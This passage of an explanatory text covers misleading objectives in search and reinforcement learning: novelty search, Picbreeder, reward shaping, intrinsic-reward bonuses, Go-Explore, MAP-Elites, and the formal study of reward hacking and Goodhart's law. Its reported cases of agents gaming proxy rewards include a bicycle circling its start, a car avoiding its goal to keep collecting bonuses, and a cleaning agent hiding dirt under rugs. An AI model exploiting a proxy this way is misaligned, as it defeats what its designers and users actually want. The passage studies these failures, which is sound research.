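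Describing each robot by its distance score hurt the search much more, and it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same straight-line distance from the goal can be in different parts of the maze, so a robot that had found a useful new corridor could get the same score as one in a familiar dead end. The coarse grid loses more detail in most places, but it still separates distant parts of the maze. A good description therefore has to keep the stepping stones distinct, and the designer has to guess which differences to record.

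### Splitting one objective into many

If the damage comes from reducing performance to a single number, another remedy is to keep the objective but split it into many partial scores. Ryan Boldi, Li Ding and Lee Spector tried this in *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), using lexicase selection to choose parents. For each choice, this method puts the partial scores in a random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then only those among them that do best on the second, and so on until one candidate is left.

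Suppose candidate A scores 5 on each of three parts, B scores 9, 0 and 0, and C scores 0, 9 and 0. An algorithm that selected on the total would always choose A. Lexicase selection considers the parts in random order, so it chooses B when the first part comes up first, C when the second does, and A when the third does. Each becomes a parent a third of the time. A candidate that does very well on one part and badly on the rest can therefore survive long enough to become a stepping stone.

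Boldi and colleagues compared this with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. Their approach did better on the misleading problems they tried, without an explicit reward for diversity. When the objective was not misleading, methods such as MAP-Elites generally explored more widely.

These results are evidence against the strongest interpretation of Lehman and Stanley's work, that a search must ignore the goal to get past a misleading objective. The designer must still use judgement to find a useful way to divide the score. Lehman and Stanley had already noted that splitting an objective can make a problem easier or harder.

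### The wider claim about planning

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) extended the argument beyond robots. Its central claim is that "ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". The stepping stones to a goal often look nothing like it, just as the flatworms humans descended from looked nothing like humans. The more ambitious the goal, the less likely a measure of resemblance to it is to reward the right steps.

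Lehman and Stanley cite natural evolution, which produced complex animals without aiming at any particular organism. If its goal were reproduction, large animals would be a step backwards, because they reproduce more slowly than single cells. Mathematics, art and technology also have no single final goal. Lehman and Stanley add that any fixed goal would limit such a process, because the search would either get stuck, if the goal is misleading, or reach the goal and stop.

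That last argument matters only to someone who wants innovation to continue without end. Someone who wants a robot to walk will be happy to stop the search once the robot walks. The chapter also argues that no general cure for misleading objectives can exist, citing David Wolpert and William Macready's theorem that no search method is best on all problems. The theorem averages over every possible problem, so it applies equally to novelty search.

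Stanley and Lehman developed the thesis for general readers in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), where they apply it to science, education and careers. They accept that objectives work for modest goals, but for ambitious ones they recommend following what is interesting and collecting stepping stones. In one of their examples, early computers depended on vacuum tubes, which people had invented for other purposes.

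Examples like this show that unplanned discoveries can be essential, but not how often planning fails. Estimating that would require a sample of ambitious plans, including the successful ones, and a sample of unplanned explorations, including those that produced nothing. Tracing the history of a famous invention leaves out most of both. The vacuum tube example also involved planning, since the engineers who built ENIAC from these tubes in the 1940s set out to calculate artillery tables.

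Whether measuring progress towards an ambitious goal leads the search away from it depends on what "ambitious" means. If it means that nobody knows the intermediate steps, the claim is close to true by definition, because any measure of progress would be a guess. If it means large and difficult, the Apollo programme is a counterexample. A defender could reply that the main steps to the Moon were already visible in 1961, but that reply relies on the first meaning. It is therefore more useful for a designer to ask how much anyone knows about the intermediate steps.

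Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist who studies art, questions how far creative people work without goals. In *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022), he argues that artists often combine exploration with vague, high-level goals, such as making a good painting. Such a goal helps the artist decide what to keep without specifying the finished picture. On this view, a goal that describes the end product is much more likely to mislead than one that only sets a standard for it, because the first kind penalises everything that does not yet look like the product.

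### Picbreeder: discovering an image and then aiming for it

The strongest experimental support for the wider claim comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new set of slightly altered offspring. Users could publish their results for others to continue from. Each image came from a small neural network, evolved with NEAT, that took a pixel's position and returned its shade or colour. The site as a whole had no target, yet its users found butterflies, cars, faces and a well-known skull.

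Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six of these images and made each one a target. They used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, but replaced the human user with a score for similarity to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each image, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

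| Target image | Runs that reached it | Average generations, with the original in brackets | Average connections, with the original in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | – (5) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | – (90) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 | – (74) | – (57) |

The similarity score worked when evolution only had to tune weights. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the simplest image, leaving five weights to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They attributed the failures to the stepping stones, the earlier images from which the target evolves. The ancestors of the skull include shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and for about seven generations the ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye. A more accurate measure of similarity would penalise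 those ancestors even more.

They also explain why the successful runs produced oversized networks. A search that rewards resemblance to the target image accepts any small patch that makes one part of the image more accurate, and each patch adds structure to the network. The final network reproduces the target but has several times as many connections as it needs.

One objection is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after users had found them. Any striking image would have counted as a success for Picbreeder, and thousands of other lineages did not lead to a skull. Finding something interesting is much easier than finding one particular thing. Woolley and Stanley accept that NEAT discovered the skull only once, and reply that the real achievement is a steady supply of interesting images. This is a fair reply if the aim is variety, but it does not help someone who needs a skull. They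 also report that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, which suggests that it is a rare find by any method and that the automatic score is not the only obstacle.

The results also depended on the human users, who had no common target but had taste and could see promise in an image that resembled nothing in particular. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the users with an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which viewed the images and chose among them without a target. In its basic form, this system filled its archive with dozens of minor variations on the same few shapes. Its score for visual variety was 0.614, almost the same as for random choices (0.612) and well below the human archive (0.681). Removing the target was therefore not enough to reproduce what people had done, because the quality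 of the selection also mattered.

### The same image from two different networks

Picbreeder's images are also a good test of whether the argument extends to gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all modern AI systems. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train a network to copy the skull image pixel by pixel. They first rebuilt the original network in regular layers, then trained a network with the same layout from random weights. The resulting image was practically identical to the original.

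This limits the claim that aiming for a target prevents a search from reaching it, because whether aiming works can depend on the search method. All 20 runs of an evolutionary search failed to reach the skull image, but gradient descent reached it directly. The network's layout also mattered, since gradient descent failed on the irregular wiring that NEAT had evolved.

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in how the two networks produced the image. Because the input is just a position in the image, they could draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides do not match until the final output.

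They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, with several unconnected mechanisms. "Entangled" means that things affect each other when they should be separate. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and can vary independently.

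Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink while the image remains a skull. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorts the picture without any such pattern. Kumar and colleagues argue that this difference matters for learning, because a network that has to draw a different skull could build on the first kind of organisation but not the second. They chose which weight changes to display but published the full set. They also found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

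The cause of the difference is less certain, because the two networks were produced in different ways. The Picbreeder network grew from a small one through mutation and human selection, without a target, while the copy had a fixed size and was trained towards a target by gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of discovery was crucial, since symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything like a skull, and everything that came later built on it. They also cite Woolley and Stanley's oversized networks as a hint that the target does more harm than the algorithm. But that evidence comes almost entirely from the two simplest images, and a large network is not necessarily badly organised.

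Two later studies kept the target and still got better-organised networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept a Picbreeder network's sparse wiring, reset its other weights, and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its neurons became symmetrical, although the network was still less orderly than the original. They got a similar effect by training a dense network, repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, and retraining the rest. The number of layers also had to suit the image.

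The paper measures organisation by changing one weight at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still shows the same object. Three standard ways of removing connections scored zero on all three test images, while the paper's own method always scored above zero. The test's weakness is that a weight that has no effect on the picture passes as easily as one that neatly opens a mouth.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. Lehman and Stanley are among the authors of this paper as well. Alongside the main network, they trained a second one, with a very narrow middle layer, to compress the main network's internal activity and reconstruct it. The main network then had to minimise

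total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the second term favours them. With this addition, some networks that learned the butterfly had clearly more symmetrical neurons. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

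Another test of the method used division in modular arithmetic. On this task, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, usually memorises its training examples long before it can solve new problems. With a standard technique that keeps weights small, the network took about 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the best version of the compression term cut this to about 8,000. But even a second network with fixed random weights sped up learning by a factor of two to three in some versions, so part of the benefit may come from any pressure towards simpler activity. The step counts also don't include the computation needed to run the second network.

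These results weaken the case that good internal organisation requires a search without a goal. Kumar and colleagues had already named changes to the network or the training method as other possible remedies. A narrower and more plausible claim still stands: low error on the target does not guarantee a well-organised network, so a designer who cares about organisation has to encourage it in some other way.

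The evidence for large language models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they point out that it might have learned one general method of adding or just covered more cases separately, and correct answers alone can't show which. Studies that look inside models are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite one in which Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by a rough rule about numbers near 40 and 50. But nobody has trained a comparable language model by open-ended search, so there is no counterpart to the Picbreeder skull that would help show whether the fixed objective is to blame.

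## Rewarding novelty alongside the task

Novelty search does not measure progress at all. In most reinforcement learning, designers keep the task reward and add a second reward that encourages exploration. This helps most when the task reward is too rare to learn from, but the agent then maximises the sum of the two rewards, and the best policy for that sum can perform poorly on the task.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

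Designers ran into this problem with simple hints about the task before they tried rewarding novelty in large neural networks. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every circle led towards the goal.

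Adding hints like this is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forward, the agent gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

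Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the policies that are best with the bonus are exactly those that are best without it.

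Suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a move forward still adds 3 points, but a move back now takes 3 away, so a round trip costs 2 points, just as it did before shaping. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses for riding from the first position to the last add up to

(0.9 × 3 − 0) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 6 − 3) + 0.9² × (0.9 × 9 − 6) = 0.9³ × 9 − 0 ≈ 6.56

The potentials of the two middle positions cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the bicycle then stays in the last position, it loses 0.9 points at every step, and those losses add up to −6.56 after discounting. The bonuses over the whole path therefore sum to zero.

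The same thing happens on any endless path, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. The bonuses always add up to −Φ(start), so they change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best. For a task that ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the final potential to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added bonus that lacks this form can make a worse policy look best.

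A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. If the estimate were perfect, the best action would have a shaped reward of zero on average and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead, but designers rarely know enough to provide such an estimate. The theorem also implies that shaping can't fix a bad reward, because the best policy under that reward stays the same. Osei's cleaning agent had a shaping bonus of this form, based on its distance from the dirt or the bin, and still learned to hide dirt under rugs.

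### Counting, predicting and random networks

When the designer has no useful hints to give, the agent can earn a bonus for novelty. Researchers call this bonus an intrinsic reward because the agent computes it from its own experience. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the total reward at each step as the task reward plus the bonus, and describes several ways to calculate the bonus.

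The simplest novelty bonus is based on counting visits. If the agent has been in a state n times, the bonus can be 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works in a small world, but in a video game the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so every screen would count as new. Pseudo-counts avoid this by using a statistical model of the screens the agent has seen. The change in the model's estimates after a new screen shows how familiar that screen was, so a screen that closely resembles earlier ones gets a high count even if it has never appeared before.

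Prediction-error curiosity uses a neural network to predict what the agent will observe after an action. The agent receives a bonus equal to the size of the prediction error. As the agent spends more time in a place, the network's predictions there usually improve and the bonus falls.

Random network distillation (RND) also measures a prediction error, but the thing to predict is artificial. One network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is

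bonus = ‖predicted numbers − target numbers‖²

These arbitrary numbers are useful because the second network gets better at matching them on familiar screens and stays bad at it on unfamiliar ones. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new images of it.

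These bonuses generally don't have the form that Ng and colleagues require. A count bonus depends on the agent's history as well as its state, and it is always positive, so the agent earns a bonus on the way out and again on the way back. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee is for potentials that stay fixed, whereas novelty diminishes during training. In a small world, this decline also limits the harm, because a count bonus is down to 0.01 by the 10,000th visit and a reasonable task reward outweighs it.

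Burda and colleagues let the agent count future novelty beyond "game over", because otherwise it would be discouraged from making a risky jump towards a secret room. They counted the game's own points only up to "game over", so that the agent could not profit from collecting an easy reward near the start, deliberately losing and repeating this forever. They therefore trained separate estimates of future points and future novelty, and added the two together.

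### The noisy television

An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can get stuck on randomness, a well-known weakness of this approach. If it comes across a television showing random static, it can't predict the next image however long it watches, so the bonus never fades and the agent may stay there instead of exploring. A coin that the agent can flip repeatedly would have the same effect.

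The reverse bonus, which rewards accurate predictions, can keep an agent away from dangerous, unpredictable places, but in a safe building the agent may just keep facing a blank wall.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. The agent may have little experience of similar situations, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have failed to find a good predictor. Only the first means that something is new. RND is designed to remove the second and third, because its target network always gives the same output for the same screen and the predictor is capable of matching it. But every frame of static is a different screen, so the bonus falls only if the predictor learns to handle static in general.

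Another remedy is to reward learning progress, which is how much the predictor improves after seeing something. If its error on static is 10 before and after, progress is zero. If its error in a new room falls from 6 to 4, progress is 2, and once it has learned the room, progress there is zero too. Burda and colleagues note that measuring progress takes a lot of computation and is hard to do on a large scale, which is why they chose random networks instead.

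Information gain is a closely related measure. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe it as the fall in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works:

information gain = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

For example, if a switch is equally likely to control any of four doors, the agent's uncertainty is two bits. A test that rules out two doors gives the agent one bit of information. Flipping a coin that the agent already knows to be fair gives it none.

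Both measures avoid rewarding pure noise, but they still reward learning irrelevant facts. A television showing documentaries would offer plenty to learn, even if none of it helped with the task. Lidayan and colleagues therefore define the value of information as the extra task reward an ideal agent could expect to earn from what it has learned. Under this definition, watching television is worth nothing unless it helps with the task. An agent usually can't calculate this value, because doing so requires the full planning that bonuses are meant to replace.

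### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

A bonus can also fail because the agent loses places it has already found. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2020) identifies two ways this can happen.

Detachment happens when the algorithm loses track of promising places to explore from. Suppose two long corridors lead from the start. The agent goes halfway down the left one, using up the novelty bonus along the way, and then happens to explore the right one. The far half of the left corridor is still new, but the near half no longer offers a bonus to lead the agent back, and the network may have forgotten the route.

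Derailment happens when an agent's own exploration stops it from returning to a place it knows. An agent that acts at random on 5% of its steps has only about a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-step route without a random action. If the route crosses a narrow bridge, one random step can end the attempt.

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to separate returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, with the best route to each, and repeats this cycle:

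1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, for example by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

The best routes are fixed sequences of actions, which may fail if anything in the game changes. In a final stage, called robustification, the program therefore trains a neural network to play the game with random disturbances, using the stored routes as demonstrations. The program uses the task reward to compare routes and train the final policy, but it relies on the archive instead of a bonus to encourage exploration.

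Go-Explore groups similar states into cells to keep the archive manageable. For Atari games, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats matching images as one cell. If the cells are too fine, every frame counts as new, and if they are too coarse, real discoveries are grouped with states the program has already seen. Go-Explore adjusts the coarseness automatically during the search.

The best-known test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Before scoring any points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump past an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Random actions almost never complete the sequence. The scores below come from Ecoffet and colleagues and from an earlier paper on the method, *Go-Explore* (2019). DQN and A3C are two standard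 reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| A3C | 67 |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 3,705 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore, using coarse screen images | 43,791 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore, also given the player's position, room, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The table shows how much exploration mattered in this game, but it is not a fair ranking of bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same improved version of DQN. The older pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, matching the newer bonuses, so part of the apparent progress came from better learning algorithms. The RND bonus in this comparison also lacked the other techniques from its original paper, where the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms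 on the first level.

Go-Explore had an advantage over most earlier agents because it could restore saved games instead of playing through from the start. It also searched without the random disturbances that many of those agents faced throughout training. A robot in a real kitchen has no saved state to restore. Ecoffet and colleagues partly addressed this with a version that trains a policy to return to chosen cells. This version can also handle randomness throughout.

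Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only for placing the object on the right shelf. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Adding a count bonus, based on the same cells as Go-Explore's archive, did not help. The arm earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which they attribute to derailment. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves with a fiftieth of the frames, and its final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. This is better evidence for returning first than the Atari scores, because Go-Explore and the count-bonus agent used the same cells to measure novelty.

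### MAP-Elites: the best of each kind

Go-Explore's archive resembles that of MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. For a six-legged robot, the features might be how much it uses its left and right legs, and the score might be its speed. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

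1. Pick a candidate from an occupied cell of the grid.
2. Make a slightly altered copy and run it.
3. Find the cell that matches the copy's behaviour.
4. Keep the copy if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there.

Suppose a new robot limps at a speed of 3, using mostly its left legs, and its cell is empty. The algorithm keeps it. Another new robot walks at a speed of 8 on all its legs, but the algorithm discards it because its cell already holds a robot with a speed of 9. Candidates compete only with others that behave similarly, so a slow one can survive as a stepping stone.

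Pure novelty search would ignore both robots' speed. It might find the limping gait and then move on without making it faster. MAP-Elites keeps improving every gait and ends with a collection of good ones. *Quality Diversity* (2016), whose title names this family of methods, cites a robot that used such a collection to adapt its walk after damage.

As in novelty search, the results depend on which features the designer chooses. Features help most when new behaviour tends to bring higher scores, as with a maze robot's final position. The number of legs on a simulated creature is less helpful, because trying new numbers of legs does not in itself lead to better walking. *Quality Diversity* reports that, when a problem is misleading enough, unhelpful features can keep the search from finding the best solutions. Its remedy is to use several descriptions of behaviour at once, so that one can guide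 the search while another records the variety the designer wants.

### Software and robot agents in 2026

Novelty is easier to measure in software than in the physical world. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measures it using code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run. The paper's agent, JAMEL, explores web applications by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A step earns 1 point if it runs code that has not run before in the session, and 0 otherwise. Static on a screen would earn nothing after its code had run once, and the agent cannot keep earning points by switching between two familiar pages.

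The agent has to remember what it has tried, which takes more computing resources as the session gets longer. In JAMEL, a small model compresses each earlier step into a single vector, and a larger model uses these vectors to choose the next action. Tian and colleagues trained JAMEL to imitate a general-purpose language model's actions instead of using reinforcement learning. The language model explored 86 applications, and the researchers kept each episode up to its last step that ran new code, which gave 24,000 training examples in total.

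They tested it on ten other applications, with 50 steps in each:

| Agent | Average steps that ran new code | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with screenshots | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| JAMEL | 20.7 | 2,122 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 8.4 | 5,960 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 5.9 | 5,864 |

JAMEL explored about as well as Google's lightweight Gemini model while reading far less text. It explored much better than the two open models of similar size, but those differ from JAMEL in both memory and training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding novelty. JAMEL also got stuck on the shopping site Pinduoduo, where it kept clicking buttons behind a pop-up.

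The experiment included no task. Opening an obscure settings menu could earn as much as reaching the checkout, so the scores measure exploration, not usefulness. Tian and colleagues suggest letting an agent explore an application first and then use its memory to carry out instructions, but they leave this for future work.

Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, tested whether a novelty bonus helps with tasks a robot can't yet do. The robot's policy was GR00T N1.7, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually make such policies explore by adding random noise to their actions. This can refine a movement the robot already knows but is unlikely to produce a long new sequence. Yardımcı added a bonus based on RND:

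total reward = task reward + β × max(z, 0)

Here z measures how far the prediction error is above its recent average, in standard deviations. The weight β makes the novelty bonus for an average episode a tenth of the reward for one success, so that the robot has no incentive to drop an object just to see something new.

The weight of the novelty bonus depended on the starting values of the running averages. When Yardımcı set these from the first batch of data, the bonus stayed close to its target in a replay of stored episodes. With standard default values, the projected bonus rose to between 2.3 and 2.9 times the reward for a success, so it could become the robot's main source of reward rather than a mild encouragement.

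The first results on new tasks were negative. Two training runs used the same 90 simulated tasks, including 65 that the starting policy had failed in all ten attempts. On these 65, the robot with the bonus succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes, and the robot without it in 5 of 1,106. The novelty signal still worked fairly well. It rated an episode of an unsolved task as more novel than an episode of a solved one 82% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

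The bonus may also have helped the robot keep its older skills. On ten older tasks that were not part of this training, the starting policy succeeded in 74 of 100 episodes. After training, the robot with the bonus succeeded in 75 and the one without it in 66, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). With only one run of each kind, neither result is conclusive. Yardımcı also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which a novelty bonus did slightly worse than action noise, with 55.5% success against 58.4%, and 10.5% against 13.3% on the hardest tasks.

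Yardımcı gives two possible explanations for why further runs might also fail. If the robot reaches more unfamiliar states, reaching them is not enough, and learning progress might be a better signal. If it does not, the bonus was too weak to change its behaviour.

### When the bonus becomes another proxy

Rewarding novelty helps when new experiences lie on the way to the task reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to find keys to open doors to new rooms. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone, without showing them the score, and four of five runs in their best setting still reached a top score of 6,700. But the scores were not consistently high, because agents became less likely to pick up objects once doing so was familiar and earned less bonus. So a task that requires doing the same thing well every time needs a reward for the task itself.

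A bonus that never fades can compete with the task permanently. Lidayan and colleagues show this with Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must back up one slope of a valley to gain enough speed to reach a goal on the other. Every step costs 1 point until the car reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. They added a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. The car climbed higher early in training but then learned to avoid the goal, a form of reward hacking in which the bonus was the proxy. Reaching the goal would have ended the episode and the bonuses with it, so staying in the valley was worthwhile whenever the bonus averaged more than 1 point per step.

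Turning the same distance into a potential, as Ng and colleagues recommend, removed the incentive to avoid the goal but did not help the car learn. This was probably because the car lost points whenever it rolled back down, which it has to do to gain speed. A third version used the greatest distance the car had reached at any time in training, so only a new record raised the potential, and the car lost far fewer points by rolling back. With this version, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

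This version depends on the agent's whole history, which the original theorem does not allow. Lidayan and colleagues proved a new guarantee for such potentials, provided they never fall and have an upper limit. Eventually the potential has almost no room left to rise, so the bonus can no longer make a clearly worse policy look best. The number of different places visited meets both conditions in a finite world, but the latest prediction error does not, because it can go up and down forever.

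One experiment compared the two kinds of bonus on 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the bonus was based on a potential equal to the number of levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers early on and then settled on the right one. When the bonus was for variety in its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the right lever and useless ones, because this gave it a higher combined reward and bonus.

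The guarantee does not cover how long the distraction will last, and designers disagree about how to extend it to other bonuses. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers a way to convert any bonus so that it leaves the best policies unchanged in tasks made up of separate episodes. Lidayan and colleagues object to a related method by Forbes and colleagues, which cancels all of an episode's bonuses at the last step. They argue that the reward for learning should not disappear when an episode ends, because what the agent learned is still useful in the next one.

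## When the reward is a poor stand-in for what people want

The bonus in Mountain Car was a proxy that competed with a sound task reward. Often the task reward is itself a proxy, because designers cannot measure what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system that engineers train on clicks or watch time when it should improve users' wellbeing. An agent that learns well from such a reward succeeds at the wrong task. Reward hacking is also commonly called specification gaming, because the system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

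### Why almost every proxy can conflict with the goal

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* turns the idea into a test on pairs of rewards. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves on the proxy can never do worse on the true reward.

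Very few pairs of proxy and true rewards pass this test. The room-cleaning robot's proxy of one point per room was safe when the attic was truly worth 1 and the kitchen 2, but only because the robot had to pick a definite set of rooms. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. The attic policy scores higher on the proxy, although the kitchen policy is truly worth nearly twice as much.

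The same thing happens in any environment where an agent can mix its actions in any proportion. If two policies differ in true value but score equally on the proxy, a tiny change to one of them can make the worse one score higher. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. This remains true when considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

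With a finite list of policies, there are unhackable pairs of reward functions that rank policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the proof, where the argument fails in a degenerate case in which the policies' behaviour varies along only one line. It also applies the same test to planning agents. A planner with the right reward but a wrong model of the world can prefer the worse of two policies. For planners, even a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a useful, safe model exists.

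These theorems imply that a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning a house, will conflict somewhere with the rest of what people value, but they don't measure how much this matters. The definition counts tiny conflicts, and conflicts between policies that no training run would produce. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts an agent that would do great good while scoring badly, such as the paper's example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Predicting actual harm requires knowing how strongly training optimizes the proxy and what errors the proxy has.

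### Goodhart's law with 100 candidates

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Random error alone is enough to cause the mildest version of this problem. Suppose an agent produces 100 candidate answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each answer's proxy score is its true value plus independent noise with the same distribution, and the designer keeps the answer with the highest proxy score.

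Adding the two gives proxy scores with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for its true value, which for averages of zero is

expected true value = proxy score × var(true value) / [var(true value) + var(noise)]

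The two variances are equal here, so half of the winner's score is luck and the winner is worth about 1.8. A designer who expects the winner to be worth its full score will be disappointed, but choosing the top scorer was still right, and choosing from more candidates would be better. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7.

This changes if the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the noise is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then typically scores about 12 and is worth only about 0.26. The highest-scoring of 10,000 typically scores about 120 and is worth about 0.03. An extreme score almost always comes from extreme noise, so it provides hardly any information about the answer.

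Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting on a proxy can end up achieving nothing. If a proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the options above a proxy threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

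Neither case makes the winner worse than an average candidate. That happens only if the error tends to be larger when the true value is lower, as when an exploit uses up time or materials that the real task needs. For example, a cleaning robot that spends the day emptying and refilling its bin has no time to clean anything else.

### From a boat race to learned reward models

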